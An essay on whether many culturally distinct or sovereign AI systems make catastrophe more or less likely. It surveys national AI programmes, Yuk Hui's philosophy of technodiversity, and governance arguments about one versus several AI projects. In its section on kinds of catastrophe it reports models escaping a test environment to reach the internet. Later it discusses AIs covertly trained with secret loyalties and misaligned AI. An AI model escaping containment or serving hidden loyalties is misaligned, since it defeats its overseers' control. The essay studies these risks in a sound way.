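# Whether many culturally distinct AI systems make catastrophe more or less likely

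## What counts as a culturally distinct AI system, and which catastrophes are in question

A culturally distinct AI system is one that its makers have built for, or adapted to, the language, knowledge or values of a particular society. Philosophers, governments and AI researchers disagree about whether having many such systems, rather than a few, would make catastrophe less likely. Catastrophe in this debate means harm so large that the affected societies could not readily recover, such as an engineered pandemic or lasting rule by whoever owns the most powerful AI systems.

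*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government programmes by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (last updated August 2026), reports that companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models, and that the two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI. Supporters and critics of diversity both start from this concentration. Supporters see it as the danger, because if most of the world relies on two or three systems, one flaw can cause failures everywhere on the same day, and one company's or one country's values may become permanent. Critics worry more about the remedy, because more developers means more safety standards, some of them poor, and states that race each other have less time for caution.

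In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. AFP's reporters, in Boursorama's *IA* (2026), gave the order as a concrete example of Europe's lack of sovereignty over AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, an analysis from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, grants that the incident pointed to dangerous capabilities, but finds that foreign reaction centred on an American "kill switch" and strengthened the case for national models. It adds that governments may come to value shared safety above independence if powerful models spread widely enough to cause serious harm across borders, for instance by disabling critical infrastructure.

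Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A ministry that puts a national name on an American model and a laboratory that trains its own model from scratch can both claim to add to the diversity of the world's AI systems, although they have done very different things.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight or parameter, and a large model has hundreds of billions of these. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.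 This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. The mix of examples matters for culture as well as skill. Models tend to perform worse in languages other than English because the training data contain less of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data. A developer can use it to specialise a model in radiology or to improve its Thai. Developers also reward the outputs they want and penalise the rest. This teaches a base model to answer politely or to refuse. Operators can shape a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by placing standing instructions at the start of every conversation. The effect lasts only while the instructions are in place.

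Developers can add safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from causing or assisting serious harm, at each of these points. They remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that block harmful questions or answers, and monitor how people use the product after release. A company that sells access over the internet controls all of these safeguards. With an open-weight model, whoever downloads the weights decides whether to run a filter or monitor use. They can also train the model further, and even training for a harmless purpose can in principle weaken the refusals, because it changes the weights that produce them. Researchers have tested how often this happens.

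### Four degrees of difference

AI systems that governments and companies present as local differ in how much of the system local people determined. We distinguish four degrees, which we call locally instructed, locally fine-tuned, home-trained and differently conceived.

A locally instructed system is a foreign model with local directions on top, such as to answer in Arabic or to follow national law. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, announced a similar plan in November 2026. Arab News' *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* reports that its chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised to have an open-weight model with three trillion parameters running on Saudi infrastructure by December. Amin credited Saudis with the software and the infrastructure, but described the model as something the company was "bringing". Local hosting changes who can switch the system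 off and where its data are stored, but the model keeps the knowledge, habits and refusals its maker trained into it, except where instructions steer them. In Khaleej Times' *Sovereign AI emerges as next battleground for Gulf economies* (2026), Andrew Chen of Magna AI, a company based in Riyadh, complains that a model able to communicate in Arabic is not the same as one designed for the region. Chen has a commercial interest in this distinction because he sells the second kind, but it is still valid.

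Fine-tuning goes further, because it changes the weights. It is also the usual choice, since it costs a fraction of what training a new model does. CNAS counts roughly 63 government-backed model projects, of which 25 disclose a base model that somebody else made, and Llama, from the American company Meta, appears in 14 of them. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds almost no Chinese base models before 2025, but now finds Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. Egypt and Uganda have little in common culturally, yet both now have models built on Qwen, and those models may share any errors or blind spots Qwen acquired in training. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM is a borderline case, because the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support and the base is reportedly a proprietary Chinese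 model whose weights are not public.

The builders of a home-trained model start from random numbers and choose the data themselves. A well-documented example is A.X K1, from December 2025, built by a South Korean consortium under the telecoms company SK Telecom. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. The consortium pre-trained it for about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, using some ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) of web pages, code, books, Korean documents and synthetic text. One aim was to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models", according to its technical report, which CNAS quotes. Home training gives builders more control over languages, sources and refusals than fine-tuning does, but the resulting model isn't wholly independent. Much of the web is available to all developers, and Bengio and colleagues note that most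 leading models use the same design, the transformer, which learns which parts of the input matter for interpreting the rest. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A home-trained model distilled from a foreign one is influenced by it without using any of its weights.

A differently conceived system would be built on another technical idea of what intelligence is. This degree of difference is closest to what the philosopher Yuk Hui calls technodiversity, in which technologies differ in their aims and ideas and not only in who owns them. Recent examples come from research laboratories and have no cultural motive. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learns from video by predicting an abstract description of the missing parts of a scene, whereas a language model predicts the next word. Its method is substantially different,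 but it comes from one of the American companies whose dominance worries advocates of diversity. None of the national programmes described below differs this much. Soket, the Indian company behind the EKA-1 model, calls its design a "sparse hybrid", but EKA-1 is still a language model.

### Two different counts

"Many AI systems" can mean many frontier projects, which build models at or near the highest capability in the world, or many models in use. People in the debate often switch between these meanings, although the two counts can change independently. A government that fine-tunes Llama for its civil service adds one model in use and no frontier project. If that civil service and several others then replace their own models with one from a new frontier company, there are more frontier projects but fewer models in use.

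The worry about a race depends on the number of frontier projects, while the hope that some systems could serve as backups when others fail depends on the number of models in use that don't share a parent model or a flaw. If sixty countries have their own chatbots, we still don't know how many frontier projects there are, and we know very little about how many of the chatbots could serve as backups.

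Where the frontier ends is debatable, and South Korea is the hard case. In August 2026 the best Korean model scored 47 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. It was 16 points behind the world leader, down from 19 at the previous state evaluation, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. Two days later CNAS judged that all home-trained sovereign models "lag far behind the frontier", with about two-thirds having fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI. Korea's LG AI Research wants to finish a frontier-level model by January 2027. So far its own tests put its interim model, K-EXAONE 2.5, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization in pursuit of a “technology supergap”*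 (2026).

Company claims need the same caution. According to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*, Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, claimed in October 2026 that it is one of very few firms building frontier AI for a worldwide market. But in the August comparison, all four Korean teams had scored above the main Canadian and European models.

### Four kinds of catastrophe

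Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. There have been small precursors. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, which Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS call the first publicly known incident of its kind. Each additional frontier project is another place where control can fail, and a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe, although other strong systems might help contain it.

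In deliberate misuse, people use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker needs only one model that is both capable and permissive enough, so the least careful developer sets the level of this danger for everyone.

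Hospitals, banks and public offices that depend on AI could also lose it at the same moment because of a shared defect, an attack or an order from a foreign government. Having more models provides redundancy only if some keep working when others fail.

The last kind of catastrophe is a lasting concentration of power or values, in which a company, a state or a single moral outlook gains a dominance that later generations cannot undo. When this happens with values, writers call it value lock-in. Having more independent AI developers makes a worldwide monopoly harder, but an unaccountable government could use a national model to entrench itself at home.

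The number of AI systems affects each kind of catastrophe through a different mechanism, so a change that lowers one danger can raise another. For example, a free, highly capable open-weight model might protect a hospital if a foreign supplier cut off its AI service, but it might also help a poisoner.

### Sovereign AI programmes late in 2026

Most of the evidence about distinct systems comes from sovereign AI, which is AI that a state builds or controls at home to avoid depending on foreign providers. The term has no settled meaning, as Samira Gazzane acknowledges in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). CNAS counts only projects that a government backs with material public investment and explicitly ties to national strategic interests. It found one such project in January 2023 and 184 across 67 countries in June 2026. Most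 are data centres and other infrastructure, and 32 per cent are models.

At least 21 of the roughly 63 model projects train from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024. If another 25 disclose a foreign or shared base, outsiders cannot tell the origin of the remaining 17 or so. CNAS's August commentary puts the share trained from scratch at about 40 per cent, whereas 21 out of 63 is a third, so these proportions are rough.

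India has the broadest effort. 김 (2026), in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, a country-by-country survey for ZDNet Korea of 2 December, reports that the Indian government had chosen 20 model projects from 506 applications by August, within a five-year AI budget of 103.7 billion rupees. Soket, with about twenty employees, received $21 million of public support, mostly as access to chips. It spent $2–3 million on the final training of EKA-1, a model with 26.3 billion parameters, and $10–12 million on the research as a whole. EKA-1 covers India's 22 scheduled languages, and Soket also trained it on about twenty others from developing countries, including Burmese and Sinhala. Gupta (2026), in *India’s AI Push*, describes another home-trained Indian model, Chariot-1, launched on 25 November. Its engineering reflects a local need in a modest way, since its developers gave it a shared alphabet across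 Indian scripts, which they say cuts the number of tokens needed for Indian text by up to 2.5 times.

South Korea has chosen to back fewer and larger models. In August its science ministry cut the state project to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated the startup Motif Technologies, whose Motif 3 had outperformed every other model from outside the United States and China. 박 (2026) reports in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* that the ministry will choose the final two early in 2027.

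Elsewhere the pattern is mixed. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the weights, training data and methods of Apertus in September 2025. The canton of Ticino has since fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model beats Meta's Llama Scout at that task. Germany is funding Soofi, a planned model of 100 billion parameters meant to reflect European values and regulation, and Japan selected 16 new projects in June 2026 for help with computing power. The United Arab Emirates, whose state institute released the Falcon models in 2023, now also has a project that uses Qwen, so one country can work at two degrees of distinctness at once. Canada will buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. According to Global News, the terms include keeping Cohere's headquarters in Canada and continuing its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

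ICTworks, a website on technology in international development, argues that such programmes are sovereign only in fine-tuning and depend on foreign suppliers for everything else. This criticism is largely right about chips but too sweeping about models, since India, South Korea and Switzerland now have models trained at home.

Governments mostly cite control as their reason for backing domestic AI. Ryu Je-myung, the South Korean vice-minister, pointed to export controls, national security and economic sovereignty. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, spoke of "technological and strategic autonomy" when he presented EKA-1, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Releaseas Indigenous Foundation Models EKA-1, Dhīr 2B And Dhīr 5B* (2026). Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that middle powers distrust the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities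 compel US companies to hand over data they store abroad. CNAS lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy as motives, but not protecting the world against catastrophe. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, came closest to giving that reason when he announced the Cohere investment in October. He called the concentration of the most powerful models in a few firms and countries a risk to sovereignty.

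## Yuk Hui's case for technological diversity

Yuk Hui wants technologies that rest on different ideas of what technology is for, whereas India, South Korea and Canada want AI that no foreign government can switch off. A country could gain full control of its AI without adding to the kind of diversity Hui wants. Hui studied computer engineering in Hong Kong, wrote a doctorate in London under the French philosopher of technology Bernard Stiegler, and now holds a chair at Erasmus University Rotterdam.

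### Cosmotechnics

Some anthropologists and philosophers regard technology as a human universal, because people everywhere make tools that extend their bodies and store memories outside their heads. In *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, Hui (2017) pairs this claim with an opposite one, that each society's picture of the world allows some techniques and rules out others, so there are many technologies. He presents them as an antinomy, Kant's term for two contradictory claims that both seem well founded. Hui accepts part of the first claim, but his project depends on the second.

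Hui calls these many technologies cosmotechnics, and gives a "preliminary" definition of the word as the "unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities". The cosmos here is the order that a society sees in the world, including what it takes an animal or a tree to be. The moral is how people ought to live within that order. When they farm, heal or build, they act on both. In *I don't think we can get a fairer world*, an interview with the Basque magazine Argia, Hui gave the example of a community whose beliefs may forbid catching small fish, since otherwise there would be none the next year. The belief about nature and the method of fishing are hard to separate.

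Medicine is a larger example. In the June 2020 interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui contrasts modern Western medicine, which applies science to the body as if it were a mechanism, with traditional Chinese medicine, which tries to restore harmony and describes the body in the vocabulary of Chinese cosmology. He reconstructs Chinese thinking about technology from two old terms, *dao*, the way or order of things, and *qi*, a tool or utensil (a different word from the *qi* that means energy).

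Hui's favourite illustration comes from the *Zhuangzi*, a classic Daoist text. The butcher Pao Ding has used one knife for nineteen years and it's still sharp, because he guides the blade through the gaps between bones and tendons. Good butchers replace their knives every year, and bad butchers every month. Hui reads the story as showing that Pao Ding's skill comes from understanding the order of the animal, which a better knife would not have given him.

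Hui concedes that generalisations as broad as these have exceptions. He also rejects the popular claim that Eastern thought is organic and Western thought mechanistic. He told Perera and Koh (2024), in *Placing Technology*, that Chinese intellectuals and Western scholars of China adopted this opposition only in the early twentieth century.

### How many technologies became one

Hui (2020) argues in *For a Planetary Thinking* that Asian countries were mistaken to treat technology as neutral when they modernised. He draws on the historian Arnold Toynbee's account, in which East Asian countries turned Europeans away in the sixteenth century because they brought both a religion and a technology. In the nineteenth century the Europeans offered only the technology, and the same countries accepted it as a neutral force that their own thought could master. Hui thinks technology is never neutral in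 this way because infrastructure contains assumptions about what is valuable and what counts as knowledge, and people who adopt the infrastructure gradually adopt the assumptions.

They also had little choice, since Western powers had used superior technology to defeat China, Japan and other Asian civilisations. Hui told CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a Barcelona cultural centre, that modernisation is a form of colonisation because it makes knowledge and world views uniform. The result is a "mono-technological culture", in which nearly everyone treats technology as a means of mastering nature, regardless of who owns the machines.

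The most important passage for the debate about AI is in the 2020 interview. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, remarked that Chinese cosmotechnics seemed so far to consist of gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Without defending either as an expression of Chinese culture, Hui answered that the question was not just whether China could build better 5G mobile networks or a better algorithm for its social credit system, which rates the conduct of people and companies. He said both "contribute to the mono-technological culture of the present". He was more interested in whether Chinese thought could produce a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress.

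For Hui, technology doesn't become more diverse when its owner changes, or even when a different country leads the world. In 2017 he argued that a new world politics must not be the old one led by China or Russia instead of the United States. He wrote in 2020 that when countries that have served the West as factories and markets overtake their former masters, power changes hands but works as it did before.

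### Against a single future

The singularity is the supposed point at which machines, or technologically enhanced people, surpass human intelligence. Hui opposes it as a goal, and names Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as representatives of the unified global system he wants to prevent. He objects to the idea that all of history leads to a single endpoint. He finds an early version of this idea in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic thinker who expected technology to envelop the globe and culminate in a "super brain". Teilhard thought this would make Christian love universal, but Hui thinks it would spread one set of Western beliefs to everyone.

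In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) calls the singularity a myth so far, and says that presenting it as the near future is harmful because the prophecy can fulfil itself. If companies announce that machines will replace human workers, and universities train engineers for those companies, replacement becomes more likely even though nobody has chosen it over the alternatives.

Instead Hui wants to "fragment the world according to difference". Kunstkritikk's *Planetary Thinking* summarises the aim as many deeply different developments that can cross-pollinate. In *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) Hui writes that fragments should join one another "through resonances but not through borders or doors", so he is not calling for closed blocs. Planetary thinking, his name for the outlook he recommends, means creating new diversity rather than restoring the past. He says that tradition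 matters to it, but that preserving tradition is not enough.

According to CREATe (2025), the Glasgow research centre that hosted his lecture "In Defence of Technodiversity", Hui criticised both the wish to speed AI up and the wish to slow it down, and offered technological pluralism as an alternative. The lecture's abstract describes people as having accepted the industry's agenda without having the means to change it. Hui notes in his ChatGPT essay that acceleration in physics is a change in velocity, which includes direction, so a car that turns a corner at constant speed is accelerating. He wants AI to accelerate in this sense, by changing direction. He therefore proposed in 2023 that, instead of suspending AI development, people stop treating machines as imitation humans and develop them as aids that extend what their users can do.

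Even if Hui is right about direction, speed may still matter. It takes time to find out whether a new kind of system is safe, and to invent an alternative to the existing kind. A slowdown might give technodiversity a better chance, and Hui does not explain why the two could not be pursued together.

### Pesticides and the three diversities

In the 2020 essay, Hui claims that biodiversity and noodiversity, the variety of ways of thinking, both depend on technodiversity, because people act on their surroundings through tools. If everyone has the same tools, everyone will deal with animals, land and other people in much the same way.

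Hui explained this to Argia with the example of pesticides. Farmers in different places once dealt with pests in different ways, based on local knowledge. Then pesticides became the single solution everywhere, regardless of their effect on the surroundings. Many species disappeared, and now, he says, people don't know what to do. He concludes that it makes no sense to say "protect birds" without asking which technologies people use.

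In Hui's pesticide example, one method did the same damage in many places at once and displaced the knowledge people would have needed to replace it. Ten competing pesticide manufacturers would not have helped with either harm. But Hui leaves out what farmers gained, and a fair comparison would include the harvests that older methods failed to save.

This is the closest Hui comes to arguing that diversity protects against simultaneous failure. His teacher Stiegler (2022) came closer in *Noodiversity, Technodiversity*, which describes people and computer networks as parts of one planetary organism that is "extraordinarily vulnerable and dangerously dependent". Hui's main complaint is that a uniform world leaves people with fewer ways to think and live, rather than that it is fragile.

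### What would count as a different AI

Hui agreed when Argia's interviewer suggested that there is no diversity in artificial intelligence. He recognises that the field's idea of intelligence has changed. Its founders tried to represent the world in symbols and derive conclusions by logic, whereas today's neural networks learn from examples. But he thinks the newer approach is still very limited, because its developers assume that intelligence is the ability to analyse facts and that more data will bring better results. For example, when face recognition systems fail on black faces, developers add more black faces to the data, and Hui doubts that this will make the world fairer.

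Most national language models would not count as technodiversity by this standard. Hui was talking about 5G and face recognition, so applying his standard to language models is an inference, though a small one. EKA-1 benefits speakers of the languages it covers, but its makers took the usual approach of training a standard kind of model on more data. SK Telecom's A.X K1 reduces Korean dependence on foreign companies, just as a better Chinese 5G network reduces dependence on Western ones. Meta's V-JEPA 2 departs further from the standard method than either model, but a different technical method is not a cosmotechnics unless it also serves a different idea of how to live.

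It is much less clear what would qualify as a culturally distinct AI. Hui (2021), in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes broadening the concept of intelligence using the work of Mou Zongsan, a twentieth-century Confucian philosopher. Kant denied that humans have "intellectual intuition", a direct grasp of things as they are in themselves, while Mou held that Chinese philosophy recognises and cultivates it. Hui aims to show that analysing data is only one conception of intelligence among several. But if intellectual intuition is a human achievement that takes moral cultivation, the concept may help identify what machines lack without giving engineers any guidance on what to build.

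His most recent book, *Kant Machine* (2026), makes the gap more visible. Roome (2026), in a *Book Review* of it, reports that Hui proposes following the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with a "Kant test" of whether a machine can be moral. For Kant, being moral means using reason to give laws to oneself. Hui argues that no machine can pass, because machines always follow rules imposed by others. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), he said in a July 2026 interview that AI alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, is the wrong question, because norms differ between cultures and even within one country.

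This last point is also a problem for national AI, because a government that trains a model on "national values" has to choose among the values of its own citizens. But alignment may not need moral autonomy to prevent catastrophe. A model that reliably refuses to help with a biological weapon is useful even if it merely follows a rule, and people with very different norms may want that rule.

### What Hui does not claim

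Hui does not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is or argue that more systems would make one less likely. He told Perera and Koh that AI apocalypses, robot revolts and intelligence explosions are myths that are turning into an ideology, and he called the ecological crisis much more concrete. In the ChatGPT essay he compared the fear of AI with early fears of trains, cars and planes, which few people now expect to slip out of control. The comparison is less convincing now that OpenAI's models have escaped from a test environment.

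He also does not explain how different cosmologies would make systems fail differently. Two systems could embody different ideas of the good life and still run on the same chips or contain the same software bug. His work bears more directly on value lock-in, since he objects to the domination of one form of life. But he does not say how many independent systems would prevent such domination, a question that belongs to arguments about the concentration of power.

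### Does the idea have a mechanism?

In *Technology After Hegemony*, a review of Hui's *Art and Cosmotechnics*, Norton (2022) complains that Hui offers few examples and that the project's aim is hard to make out. To illustrate the project, Norton has to use an anecdote from Hui's first book. At a workshop of the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web, a European programmer suggested ordering all objects like a family tree. Chinese and Japanese participants pointed out that this would cause difficulties in languages with several characters for maternal and paternal relatives.

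The anecdote shows, on a small scale, how a designer's assumption can enter a standard and then fail to fit other people's lives. But the obvious fix is a more flexible standard, which requires no new conception of technology. Hui himself wrote in 2017 that what he had said was not enough to make a programme, and he told Perera and Koh that technodiversity was the beginning of an attempt and not yet a solution.

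Hui's best practical example concerns Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. In 2023 a Brazilian organisation approached him about its arrival in the Amazon rainforest. Indigenous communities could now join the existing platforms and order goods online, but Hui asks whether they could have other kinds of social network, suited to other kinds of community. People could test designs for such networks, although Hui reports none.

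In 2026 the Dutch Research Council gave Hui 1.5 million euros for a project called "Technodiversity: A New Lens on AI". According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant*, he will study the history of ideas behind AI, the political economy of automation, and approaches to technology from several cultures. A decade after he introduced the concept, applying it to AI is still a research plan. The objection holds for now, at least against anyone who cites Hui as evidence that diversity makes AI safer.

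### Can it serve nationalism?

A call for every culture to recover its own technological thought could easily please a nationalist government. The blogger alextglee, in *After Europe, Before the World*, recalls the Kyoto School, a group of Japanese philosophers whose critique of Western modernity became entangled with nationalism and imperial ideology around a 1942 symposium. He grants that Hui does not offer Asia as Europe's successor, but worries that Hui keeps using categories such as East and West without always showing how to keep them from becoming fixed cultural essences. Norton has the same worry about Hui's phrasing.

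In the 2020 essay, Hui writes, "Planetary thinking is not nationalist thinking", and in 2017 he distanced himself from René Guénon and Aleksandr Dugin, who treat tradition as fixed. In e-flux's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics*, he says that differences between cultures are historical and that people must avoid treating them as permanent. He also does not think that a state may excuse an injustice, such as the abuse of women, as part of its culture. He admits that avoiding both this relativism and a domineering universalism is an unresolved problem.

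A harder problem is who would do the work. Hui wants an "epistemological diplomacy" between ways of knowing, which scholars are more likely to start than diplomats. But outside the United States and China, much of the money for new models comes from governments that want strategic autonomy. Tan, in *Yuk Hui, 'Machine and Sovereignty'*, finds the problem unsolved in Hui's political theory too. In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui considers a scenario, borrowed from the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani, in which states give their military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. Tan objects that the gift would become another way for states to use their technology abroad. Hui's texts do not support nationalism, but he names no institution that could pay for technodiversity without wanting a national return.

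### Do engineering constraints push systems together?

AI may have to meet the same technical demands in every culture, just as a bridge has to bear its load whatever its builders believe about heaven and earth. Developers in Seoul, Zurich and Hangzhou have adopted the transformer because it works, and researchers can measure how similar the resulting models are. Neural networks also displaced symbolic AI largely by performing better, which seems to support the idea that AI designs converge.

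Hui partly agrees. He praised the palaeontologist André Leroi-Gourhan to Perera and Koh for explaining how strongly matter shapes the invention of tools, and he said that technology's material nature gives it enormous influence over society. He insists only that religious, aesthetic and philosophical ideas also influence how people develop and use it. He could make the stronger reply that material constraints determine which design is best for a given purpose. Developers who all want the highest score on the same tests will therefore tend to arrive at similar systems, but developers with another purpose might not, just as Pao Ding and the bad butcher handled the knife very differently although both had to cut up an ox.

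Hui took part in a Berlin symposium on his work on 30 June 2026. The symposium's organisers note in ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026) that intelligence can emerge from swarms of diverse agents, and ask whether centralisation is a technical necessity or a strategy for concentrating power. They also observe that projects for diverse AI face a shortage of computing power and training data, and that Hui's latest book on AI mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity.

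Rivalry between states may be a greater obstacle to technological diversity than engineering. In Hui's account, China and Japan abandoned their technological traditions because they lost to powers with better ships and guns, not because the traditions had failed on their own terms. He traces China's present urge to modernise to that confrontation. A government that remembers such a defeat will hesitate to pursue a different kind of AI if its rivals are racing to build the most powerful version of the usual kind. In the July 2026 interview, Hui compared today's competition to Germany before 1914, whose mechanical power the philosopher Henri Bergson judged to have outgrown its inner maturity.

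## The case for several independent AI projects

Hui writes about cultures, but researchers in AI governance, who study how societies can direct and restrain AI, write mostly about companies and governments. They make three claims in favor of having several projects. When one system fails, others keep working. Rival projects have the skill and the motive to expose each other's mistakes and abuses. And when several groups control advanced AI, no single group can impose its values on everyone else.

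These claims require different kinds of independence. A backup is useful only if it lacks the flaw that disabled the main system. A rival can expose malpractice only if its staff understand the other project's technology and nobody can silence them. Several projects protect against imposed values only if different people decide how the systems behave and each group has enough power to refuse the others' demands.

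### Keeping other systems running

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue for the first claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed societies over decades. They think the usual idea of superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is incoherent. They also oppose non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models.

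They think this policy would fail, because many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and any wealthy state can afford to train a model. If it worked, they argue, there would be fewer models on the market and more applications would rely on the same one, so an attacker who found a flaw in that model could exploit it in all of them. They cite the worms (malicious programs that copy themselves between computers) that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that counted on scarcity would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked a model's weights.

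Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, which means preparing a society to absorb harm and keep functioning. Most of their measures, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, don't depend on how many AI projects exist. The pluralist measures promote competition, partly through open-weight models, and divide regulation among several bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue the pluralist measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

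Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They estimate that openly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most, so restrictions delay access only briefly. They argue that governments should use that time to screen orders for synthetic biological material and to find software flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. As a precedent, they cite programs that search for security flaws automatically. These have outperformed unaided humans for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have come to rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience needs many agencies and lawmakers to work together, and that the US government does this badly.

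The Windows example is good evidence for having several unrelated models in use, but weaker evidence for having many frontier projects, since three unrelated suppliers might protect a hospital almost as well as thirty. Screening biological orders would work equally well if the world had only one AI project. The comparison with software is also limited, because a company can repair a program within days of an attack, but nobody can recall a pathogen.

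### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of one AI project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough note. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do almost all the work people can do, and "Western" here mostly means American. Centralising would mean merging the existing projects or closing all but the leader.

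A single project would have no Western competitor to race against, so its managers would have less reason to neglect safety in order to finish first. Davidson and Hadshar expect only a modest gain in safety, because regulation could also slow a race between companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Competing companies examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them.

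Merging the American projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead, which could give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise as well, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also suffer from bureaucracy. And if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to stop.

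The effect of centralising on information security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money and closer help from the state, but it would be a more tempting target. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that centralising would probably do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources and the strongest motive to steal them.

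The comparison is clearest on concentration of power. A merged project would have more resources than any single company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, which would leave the rest of the world weaker. Its ties to the government would be closer, because a president can supervise one project more easily than five. A particular worry is secret loyalties, in which somebody covertly trains an AI to serve one person or group. Such training would be harder to detect with fewer independent experts.

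A government could write checks and balances into a single project, such as limits on its political lobbying or a duty to let other companies adapt and sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these would last. Without competitors, a monopoly doesn't have to sell good products to survive, so it keeps its promises only while somebody with power insists on them.

Their main conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way. Their best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", because of the danger from concentrated power. They say they could be wrong if strong security is possible for one project but not for several, if regulation fails to slow a race between companies, or if the danger of AI escaping human control outweighs the danger of dictatorship. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers, at less than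 10 per cent. They acknowledge that this is lower than many others' estimates and that they have not modelled the trade-off.

This last assumption matters a lot because a small group can abuse powerful AI only if the AI obeys it. A reader who thinks loss of control is far more likely than the two do has less reason to share their fear of a monopoly. Davidson and Hadshar also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

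They don't think a monopoly is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the income and both recover their costs. To stop a leader from getting too far ahead, governments could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

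### A later proposal from the same group

Forethought updated the note in March 2025 and kept the same best guess. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, also of Forethought, reached a different tentative view in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks the most desirable politically feasible option is a project under several governments, with at least a short monopoly on developing AGI. He is not confident of this, and one of his main hesitations is the concentration of power that worried Davidson and Hadshar. Forethought's earlier study, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, examined the international satellite organisation Intelsat as a possible model but did not claim that a joint project was the right approach.

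MacAskill's plan has nine founding countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, including the values the AI should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that the United States could not take sole control of the system.

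The two Forethought papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Davidson and Hadshar mainly feared a single project under one government, while MacAskill proposes a single project in which governments restrain each other. His proposal shares the pluralists' aim of preventing one government from having unchecked control, but it leaves no independent systems to fall back on, so one defect in the shared system would affect every member.

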